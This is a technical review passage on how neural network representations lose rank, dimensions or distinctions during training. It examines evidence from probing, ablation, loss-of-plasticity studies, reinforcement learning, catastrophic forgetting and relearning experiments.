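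*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested each layer with sets of three sentences. One was a paraphrase of another, and the third shared many of its words but meant something different. A layer passed if the two sentences with the same meaning were closer to each other than to the third. The paper also used the vectors from each layer for tasks such as classifying and retrieving text.

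Performance on several of these tasks dipped about 40 to 60% of the way through the models, around the point of lowest entropy. It was best in later layers, where entropy had risen again. A linear probe was also least accurate at recovering the original words from the layers with the dip. Clustering, however, mostly improved with depth, and performance on reordering search results hardly changed.

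These findings count against the claim that the most compressed layers are best, but they don't show that compression makes a layer worse, because layers at different depths also do different work. One enormous vector can also lower the entropy of the middle layers, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found, without much loss of detail in the other vectors. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so low entropy can't be the only cause.

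## Whether idle dimensions can be put back to work

An unused dimension looks the same on the task a network learned whether it is spare or belongs to a distinction the network ignores. A new task can show which it is, because the network should be able to use spare capacity for whatever the new task needs, but should lack an ignored distinction if the new task needs it.

Researchers have two ways to test whether unused dimensions can be made useful. Some freeze the network and train only a new classifier on its representations, to see what information the classifier can extract from them as they are. Others keep training the whole network, to see whether its empty dimensions come into use.

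### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers from three families, mostly on CIFAR-10, and attached a linear probe to every layer. The early layers accounted for nearly all of the final accuracy. In the 19-layer VGG19, for example, a probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of it. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

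Inside the tunnel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changes, but the rank drops steeply. The rank here is the number of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In VGG19 and fully connected networks, the rank ends near ten, the number of classes. Masarczyk and colleagues then froze the networks and trained new probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank.

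Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, but using a much larger dataset with the same number of classes made no consistent difference to tunnel length. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel. These results fit the view that a network keeps the distinctions that help it predict its labels.

The effect is not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks, most of them on a hundred ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured a tunnel's strength by dividing probe accuracy at the last layer before the output by probe accuracy at the best layer. For example, if accuracy on a new dataset peaks at 60% and ends at 45%, the ratio is 75%. The ratio, averaged over eight new datasets, was below 80% for 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95% for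 only 4.

With the training set held at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. Increasing the number of images per class had less effect. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and those were weak. Greater depth made tunnels stronger. Harun and colleagues found that an 11-layer VGG retained 89% on average, while a 17-layer one retained 69%.

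Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that unused dimensions reflect distinctions the model ignores, because cropping gives a network one more difference to ignore.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about whether the tunnel loses anything useful. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and fitted a new classifier for the first five. It scored 74.4% on the extractor's output but only 56.1% when they put the first-stage tunnel back on top of the extractor. Harun and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-18 and two sets of fifty ImageNet classes. On small images, fine-tuning recovered more accuracy with the tunnel (51.4%) than without it (45.6%).

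### Better separation, worse transfer

A more controlled comparison comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and measured how tightly each network grouped its classes:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between the vectors of two pictures from the same class, and d_total is the average over all pairs. (They used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.) A fully collapsed network would score 1. Then they tested the networks on eight other datasets, including one of car models:

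| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Car models, frozen network | Car models, whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (standard) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Across the nine losses, separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average accuracy on the new datasets. The losses differ in many ways, so a second experiment, which changed only the temperature of the cosine loss, is better evidence. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased separation from 0.63 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

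Which distinctions a network loses depends on which ones its training labels required. ImageNet's labels rarely distinguish one car model from another, but they include 25 of the 37 breeds in a dataset of cats and dogs. On that dataset, switching from the standard loss to cosine softmax lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Masarczyk and colleagues saw the same pattern in the tunnel, where accuracy fell least on a new dataset that shared nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If the empty dimensions were merely spare, there would be no reason for the drop in accuracy to depend so closely on the labels.

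### Erased or faint

None of these results shows that a distinction was erased, because the probes that failed to find it are also bad at detecting distinctions encoded with little variance. Masarczyk and colleagues trained each probe for 30 passes through the data with Adam, which rarely moves a weight further than the learning rate in one step. For ten CIFAR-100 classes, that is about 300 steps at a rate of 0.001, so few weights can have moved by much more than 0.3. With such small changes, a direction with tiny variance would hardly have affected the probe's output, even if it distinguished the classes.

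Kornblith and colleagues penalized large weights in their linear classifiers, which also made faint directions harder to use. Their nearest-neighbour classifiers compared whole vectors, so the results depended mostly on the directions with the most variance. The rank measured in the tunnel experiments can't show whether faint directions hold usable information either, because it leaves them out.

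The distinctions are probably present but faint, since a classifier could recover all ten CIFAR-10 classes from a network trained on five merged labels. A researcher could test this by rescaling every direction to equal variance and training a probe on plenty of data until it stops improving.

Fine-tuning the whole network nearly removed the differences between losses (last column of the table), except on a dataset of scenes, where cosine softmax scored 56.9% and the standard loss 63.4%. The networks differed mainly in their last few layers, so earlier layers probably still separated the cars, and fine-tuning only had to carry that distinction through to the last layer. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the last layer had kept the differences between cars.

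### Loss of plasticity

Fine-tuning a network once usually works. Training it on one task after another often works less and less well, even when the tasks are no harder, and researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. (Forgetting old tasks is a separate problem.)

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a network on a long series of tasks built from ImageNet. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever the learning rate.

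In a second experiment, they trained an 18-layer residual network on five CIFAR-100 classes and added five more at a time, still training on the old ones. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Meanwhile, more and more of its units were active less than 1% of the time. Its stable rank, another measure of how varied a layer's activity is, also fell.

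The number of idle units rose as the task kept gaining new distinctions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a network uses as many dimensions as are useful for its task.

Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline in plasticity by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random starting weights. This suggests that the idle units could have been useful, but it doesn't prove that they caused the decline, because on the ImageNet tasks a penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity without any resets.

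### Why an idle unit stays idle

Ordinary training might be expected to put idle units to work as soon as a task needs them. The gradient shows why it may not. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input x and computes

h = max(0, wx + c)

and then adds vh to the network's output. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The gradients for the unit's weights are

∂loss/∂v = δh

∂loss/∂w = δvx if wx + c > 0, and 0 otherwise

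The gradient for c is the gradient for w without the factor x. If w is 1, c is −5 and every input lies between 0 and 4, then wx + c is always negative, so h and all three gradients are zero, however large the error δ. A new task might need a unit that responds to inputs above 3. Changing c to −3 would provide one, but gradient descent won't make that change because the gradient for c is zero. Weight decay doesn't help either, because shrinking w and c by the same factor leaves wx + c negative.

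The unit carries no information, and the network can't currently use it to carry any. It can recover if someone resets it or if earlier layers change and send it larger inputs.

Smooth activation functions rarely block the gradient completely, but they can make it very small. If the same unit used GELU and its sum were −5, the gradient reaching w would be about 0.000007 times that of a fully active unit. An optimizer such as Adam can partly make up for this by rescaling small gradients.

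A direction that has become faint can also recover, though it takes time. In the earlier two-layer example, the path had strength ab, and weight decay of 0.5 made a path with a signal of 0.2 disappear. When a and b are small and equal, each changes at a rate proportional to its size, with a constant equal to the signal minus the weight decay, so both shrink at a rate of 0.3. If a new task raised the signal to 3, they would grow at a rate of 2.5, and about 120 steps would undo 1,000 steps of shrinking. If both had reached exactly zero, they would stay there, because each one's gradient is proportional to the other.

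*SingularClip* (2026) lists two causes of plasticity loss other than idle units. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which can point the wrong way when the task changes. In networks with normalization layers, some weights can also grow without changing the output. If they grow tenfold, their gradient shrinks tenfold, and a step of plain gradient descent changes their direction only a hundredth as much.

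### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. One common method trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action. The target for each prediction is the immediate reward plus the network's own earlier prediction for the next situation. This is called bootstrapping, and it makes the targets keep changing even if the task stays the same.

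Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rank of the last hidden layer as the smallest k for which

(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 0.99

where the σs are the singular values of the matrix of features. In networks trained on recorded Atari games, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions were needed by the end, and scores usually fell as the rank did. In a small grid world, where the correct predictions can be computed exactly, a linear fit to them from the network's features also got worse.

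Bootstrapping seems to be the main cause. When Kumar and colleagues trained on the rewards that actually followed, the rank did not collapse. Restarting the network from random weights at every round of bootstrapping did not prevent the collapse, so leftover idle units can't be the whole explanation.

Their analysis suggests how repeated rounds could narrow the features. In the simplest case, where the targets are the previous round's predictions, each round multiplies a direction of strength g by g/(c + g), where c measures how strongly training favours simple functions. If c is 1, a direction with g = 9 keeps 90% of its size per round and one with g = 1 keeps 50%. After ten rounds, the first has 35% of its original size and the second has 0.1%. Real rewards add new signal at each round, which offsets some of this shrinkage.

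Kumar and colleagues then tried to keep the rank high by adding a small penalty, σ₁² − σ_D², to the training objective. When a standard method called DQN learned from recorded play, the penalty improved its results on all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5%. When DQN learned while playing, the penalty lowered its median score by 11.5%.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link between rank and performance much more widely. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, higher rank went with higher scores, as before. When they included more models and settings, the correlation disappeared. In one set of 256 configurations on two games, the correlation was strong for networks with ReLU units but mostly absent for those with tanh units.

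Dead units account for much of this difference. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input contributes nothing to the rank, so a layer with D units, η of them dead, has a rank of at most D − η. Higher learning rates produced more dead units, and the number of dead units closely tracked the fall in rank. The rank of networks with tanh units did not collapse in the same way.

Gulcehre and colleagues also added a second training objective to keep the rank high. When they gave it a large weight, the rank no longer collapsed, but the scores got worse. Using more dimensions evidently doesn't help if they hold information that is useless for the task.

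### Activity, gradients and rank since 2025

Earlier work on plasticity mostly looked for dormant units, which are much less active on average than the rest of their layer. But low activity is only a rough sign that a unit cannot learn, and recent work has moved towards measuring the gradient itself. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes one such method from 2025, ReGraMa, which uses the size of units' gradients to choose which ones to reset. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) also found, in experiments where several agents learn together, that existing repair methods worked better when they targeted units chosen by its own criterion, stagnation, instead of dormant ones.

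Effective rank is an inconsistent guide to how well a training method performs. On a series of ImageNet tasks, *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that effective rank matched the order of the methods' performance, while dormancy mainly identified units with low activity. *PRIME* (2026), which trains drones to provide emergency communications, is a counterexample. A standard algorithm left 40 to 45% of units dormant and had an effective rank of 9 to 10, while PRIME's resets left only 10 to 18% dormant but gave a rank of about 7. The standard algorithm did not make better decisions despite its higher rank, and the paper suggests that noise from nearly inactive units inflated that rank.

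Another method, *FIRE* (2026), reinitializes weight matrices so that they scale all directions more equally. The paper proves that this is associated with fewer dormant units, higher effective rank and a smoother loss. Since all three change together, we can't tell from the method's success which of them matters.

Most experiments on loss of plasticity switch abruptly between tasks, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual. Experiments with abrupt switches may therefore overstate how much capacity a network would lose in ordinary use.

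### What counts as spare

A dimension is spare only if it is empty and training on the new task can fill it. Low variance establishes only that it is empty. A dead ReLU unit is wasted capacity because the network could have used it, but it isn't spare until something reactivates it.

One way to test for spare capacity is to train three networks on the new task: the old network, a copy of it with the idle units reset, and a fresh network of the same size. If the old network learns less well than the fresh one but the copy matches it, the idle units were probably capacity that training could not use. A second copy, with the same number of randomly chosen units reset, would help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the weights has the same effect. If the old network learns as well as the fresh one, either its empty dimensions were spare or the task did not need them, and ablating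 those dimensions after training would distinguish the two cases.

Whether an idle dimension can be used again depends on the task. The silent unit in the example can't learn from inputs between 0 and 4, but it becomes active and can start learning on a task that includes inputs above 5.

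## What it means to lose a distinction once represented

A network that cannot distinguish airplanes from dogs may have lost the distinction or may never have learned it. Showing that it lost the distinction requires testing an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same inputs with the same kinds of probe.

To count as lost, a distinction should be recoverable by a decoder at the first checkpoint, and ablating it there should change the output. At the second checkpoint, it should be erased, faint or disconnected. If a decoder recovers the distinction at the first checkpoint but ablating it doesn't change the output, it was already disconnected, so the network had no use of it to lose. The classifier whose ten clusters drew together into five seems to fit, since the distinction became faint. But nobody ablated it while the clusters were still far apart, so we don't know whether the output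 ever depended on it.

Suppose that a layer first produces the vector (A, B, 0), where A and B are each +1 or −1, and that the next layer uses both. After more training, B might be in any of four conditions:

| Condition of B | Layer's vector | Old probe | Fresh probe | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (A, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | None |
| Faint | (A, 0.01B, 0) | 100% | 100% | Depends on the next layer |
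| Disconnected | (A, B, 0), but the next layer ignores B | 100% | 100% | None |
| Moved | (A, 0, B), and the next layer has adapted | 50% | 100% | Output loses B |

The old probe is trained at the first checkpoint and the fresh one at the second. The old probe fails whether B has been erased or has only moved, in which case the network has lost nothing. Only a fresh probe can tell these two cases apart. Ablation identifies a disconnected distinction, and measuring variance identifies a faint one, because B's share of the total variance falls from a half to 0.01%.

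The faint case is the least clear, because a larger weight in the next layer can make up for B's small size. The network has therefore lost a faint distinction only if the distinction's effect on the output has shrunk too.

### When rank falls and performance rises

Comparing effective rank at two checkpoints can't replace these tests, because rank stays the same if a distinction moves or becomes disconnected, and it can fall while a network is gaining distinctions.

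Li and colleagues, who found that removing the strongest directions had little effect on language models, mainly studied how effective rank changes during pretraining. At many checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models, they computed the entropy rank from the eigenvalues, using the last layer's vector for the final token of each of 15,000 passages. Rank fell sharply at first, while the learning rate was still rising and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold before falling again. Training loss fell almost steadily throughout.

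The models kept improving in the third phase, as rank fell. Accuracy on SciQ rose in both the second and third phases, while most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in the third. Li and colleagues also compared the models with a program that finds the longest matching run of tokens in the training text and counts what came next. On TriviaQA, about 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter. The models' agreement with the program peaked near the end of the second phase, which suggests that later improvement came from using longer context.

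Across checkpoints, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy ranged from −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. Both quantities change during training, so this doesn't show that a lower rank improves accuracy, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. But the negative correlation is evidence against treating a falling rank as a sign of loss.

Their toy model shows how the two can go together. One matrix turns each input into a representation, and a second turns the representation into a score for each class. Some classes are much more common than others, and the representation has fewer dimensions than there are classes. Language models, whose classes are tokens, meet both conditions. Under simplifying assumptions, each singular value of the representations follows

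dσᵢ/dt = ηgᵢσᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how closely the current errors line up with direction i. As in the contrastive models that Jing and colleagues analysed, a direction that is already strong grows faster.

The common classes separate first. The representation then expands in several directions, and its effective rank rises. When the rare classes start to separate, no dimension is free for them, so training encodes them mostly along the strongest direction. That direction grows relative to the others, and the effective rank falls.

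Some made-up numbers show that this is possible without any direction shrinking:

| Class | Share of inputs | Vector before | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common 1 | 40% | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Common 2 | 40% | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Rare 1 | 10% | (0, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Rare 2 | 10% | (0, 4) | (−6, 4) |

Before the change, the two rare classes have the same vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. The variances along the two axes are 3.2 and 4, which gives a participation ratio (a measure of effective rank) of 1.98. Afterwards, all four classes have distinct vectors, but the variance along the first axis has risen to 10.4, which lowers the ratio to 1.67.

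The final fall in rank disappeared when Li and colleagues made the classes equally common, gave the representation nearly as many dimensions as there were classes, or trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The toy model is linear and assumes that training on one input doesn't affect the others, so it can't show that real language models go through the same process. Probing language models' checkpoints for particular distinctions would test whether they do.

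### Narrower output after post-training

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, through three further stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a math problem.

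Effective rank rose during the first two stages and fell during the third. Li and colleagues point out that the preference objective has the same form as contrastive learning with a single negative example. Contrastive training also tends to raise effective rank in image models.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

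If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose there are only two problems, and training makes the model much better at one and worse at the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | Average solved in 16 | Average solved in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 1% | 35% | 96% |
| After | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 56% |

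With 16 attempts, the improvement on the first problem outweighs the decline on the second. With 256 attempts, the model could already solve the first problem almost every time, so only the decline matters.

Success on the second problem could drop from 1% to 0.05% because of a small change at the output. If solving the problem depends on one unlikely choice of token, lowering that token's logit by 3 is enough, and every earlier layer could stay exactly as it was. The result shows that the model's answers became less varied, but even with the fall in rank, it doesn't show that the model lost a distinction needed for the problem. To show that, a researcher would have to find a distinction that the model used before reinforcement learning, then probe for it and ablate it afterwards.

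### Probing after a network forgets

A network trained on one task after another often gets much worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this decline comes from the representation. Their networks had a separate output classifier for each task. They give the example that if later training only reordered the neurons feeding the first task's classifier, that classifier would fail completely, although the representation would contain everything it had before.

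They trained networks on ten tasks in turn, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100. They then tested the first task again, once with its original classifier and once with a fresh linear probe trained on the first task's pictures:

| Network | Accuracy after task 1 | Original classifier after task 10 | Fresh probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
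| ResNet-101 | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

The original classifier acts as a probe fitted to the earlier representation, and it evidently fails mostly because the representation has since shifted. Forgetting appeared equal across the three networks when measured with their original classifiers, but fresh probes did better on the wider and deeper networks.

Other measures of change can exaggerate forgetting too. In a ResNet trained on two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each, a fresh probe on the last block lost only 5.7 percentage points on the first task. But an earlier study of the same setup found that linear CKA, a common similarity score that equals 1 when two representations differ only by rotation and scale, had fallen to 0.22. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, so it cannot distinguish what was erased from what became faint. In the example with A and B, CKA is 1 if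 B moves and about 0.71 whether B is erased or shrinks to a hundredth of its size. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, from 2025, notes that no well-established measure of representation forgetting exists.

Fresh probes have the opposite weakness, because they can succeed even if the network has retained nothing from the task. When Davari and colleagues showed each network its training data only once, ResNet-18 scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it. After ten tasks, a fresh probe scored 39.8% on the first task. This is partly because the probe was trained to its best accuracy on that task's pictures, but later tasks may also have taught the network general features useful for any picture. In another experiment, probe accuracy on the first task dropped at first, then gradually rose as the network trained on other tasks.

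*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that meaningful knowledge of a task remains. The paper proposes resetting the network's classifier and measuring how much performance recovers. This measures recoverable performance directly, but a new classifier could use general features just as a probe can. A better control is a network trained on every task except the first. If a fresh probe for the first task does as well on that network, its success on the original network is little evidence of what that network retained from the task.

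### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning can also make a language model stop doing something it used to do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on artificial strings of letters. One had learned mainly to count the letter "a", and they fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could answer correctly by counting "a" and adding one.

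The model's accuracy at counting "a"s collapsed, but a linear probe could still find the number of "a"s in its representations. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper. They chose the neurons whose removal helped the old task most, so the search is itself a kind of training, but deleting so few neurons is unlikely to teach a model to count. The model seems to have kept using the number of "a"s to compute its new answer, so by the conditions above it had not lost the distinction.

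Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old ability so intact. Probe accuracy dropped when Jain and colleagues used a higher learning rate to fine-tune a model whose earlier training had rarely involved counting "b".

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked what happens when such training continues for much longer. They pretrained a transformer on an artificial grammar that builds each 16-token sequence as a tree. In one version, every symbol in the tree can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, which work like synonyms. They then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol and trained the transformer on sequences that use only the remaining three.

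The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the model's output to almost none. But when the beginning of a sequence contained them, the model still predicted the last token almost as well as possible, and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of change in the weights. They trained with Adam, whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate η. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if the data keep pushing it in the same direction, but only about η√t if the pushes are random, because they mostly cancel. With η at 0.0001, a weight needs 100 steps to move 0.01 under a steady push but 10,000 under random ones. Tripling η cuts these numbers to about 33 and 1,100.

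The experiments matched this pattern at three learning rates. The time until the model stopped producing deleted expansions varied as 1/η, and the time until its representations changed varied as 1/η². The slow change continued as before when Luo and colleagues altered the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the change, while strong enough weight decay made it happen sooner.

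This slow change may not be erasure, however. Luo and colleagues trained their linear probe only on sequences made from the remaining expansions, then tested it on deleted ones. It worked at first because the model gave synonyms nearly the same vector. When it later failed, the model might have lost the symbol behind a deleted expansion or begun to represent it along other directions. Training a new probe on deleted expansions could show which had happened. The model had gained a distinction, since it now separated deleted expansions from the synonyms it had once treated as equivalent. But its predictions from deleted expansions got worse, so it was no longer using them properly.

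The same order appeared in a model that Luo and colleagues pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its vectors for coherent French sentences became more like those for the same sentences with shuffled tokens only after about 100 steps. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in two larger models that write code, but only in some cases.

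### Relearning speed

Another way to test whether a model has lost a distinction is to teach it again and measure how quickly the model learns it. Hermann Ebbinghaus used this idea in 1885 to study human memory, where people often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For neural networks, the test's main weakness is that a capable model may learn quickly whether or not it was trained on the material before.

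*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model that had memorized a secret, which an edit to its weights then suppressed. Training directly on the secret brought it back in one step, so the paper concludes that the edit had not removed it. But the unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold, so the step count can't show whether a model still has the secret. A probe provides better evidence, since it scored 1.000 on the edited model throughout. The secret therefore appears to be disconnected from the output, though confirming this would take an ablation.

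Jain and colleagues included the control that a fair test needs. They trained language models on short stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Their control never saw twists in pretraining. After one type of fine-tuning, the model and the control both wrote twists in 12% of stories. They then trained both to write twists:

| Training steps | Model that once wrote twists | Control |
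|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The head start suggests that fine-tuning had left part of the ability in place. But almost all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would then be nine stories against five. Their loss measurements also suggest that part of the ability remained, since the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

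Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, matched the control much more closely. Zhou trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A control version was trained on a different fact about Myrorak and on zoridium as the element of a different name, so its training included both words but never linked them. Both versions were then trained on the same stream of new facts, which made the old ones harder to recall. Zhou then trained both on the original fact.

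Let L(u) be the log-odds that the model gives the right answer over seven alternatives after u steps of relearning. The measure is

savings = [L(u) − L(0)] for the learned fact − [L(u) − L(0)] for the control

averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Subtracting L(0) removes each version's head start. The savings averaged 0.177, which means that relearning raised the odds of the right answer by about 19% more for facts the model had once known. In a rougher comparison, this saved about 0.7 of the roughly four steps that the model needed to learn an entirely new fact, or 18%.

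A third version had learned a wrong answer to the same question and relearned no faster than the control, so practice at answering it doesn't seem to explain the savings. But the model had only partly forgotten the facts, since it still favoured the right answer more than the control did before relearning began. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Attempts to make the model forget more completely damaged it too badly for a meaningful comparison between the two versions.

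Slow relearning is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues restored the deleted expansions at different points during fine-tuning and timed how long the model took to produce them again. Relearning took longer the later they restored the expansions, even while the linear probe was still almost perfect, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted expansions less likely and relearning had to undo that. By the end, the model relearned three of the grammar's four levels more slowly than a new network learned them from scratch. This result comes from a single run, and a new network is an imperfect control because it lacks the older model's general skills. A network that has lost plasticity would also relearn slowly, whatever it had retained, so the control should go through the same later training, as Zhou's did.

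The data used for relearning also matters, because if a model recovers answers that the data left out, the retraining probably didn't teach them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about a suppressed topic but left out direct answers to the test questions. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, after some removal methods, a target could return even when the new training data didn't contain it.

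*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten answers after training on questions in the same format about other people or things, but not after training on text about the original subjects in a different format. A model can therefore recover answers in one relearning test but not in another, even though it had retained the same information before both.

Even with a good control, fast relearning doesn't show that the layer under study still represents the distinction. An earlier layer may have kept it, as probably happened when fine-tuning restored the differences between car models.
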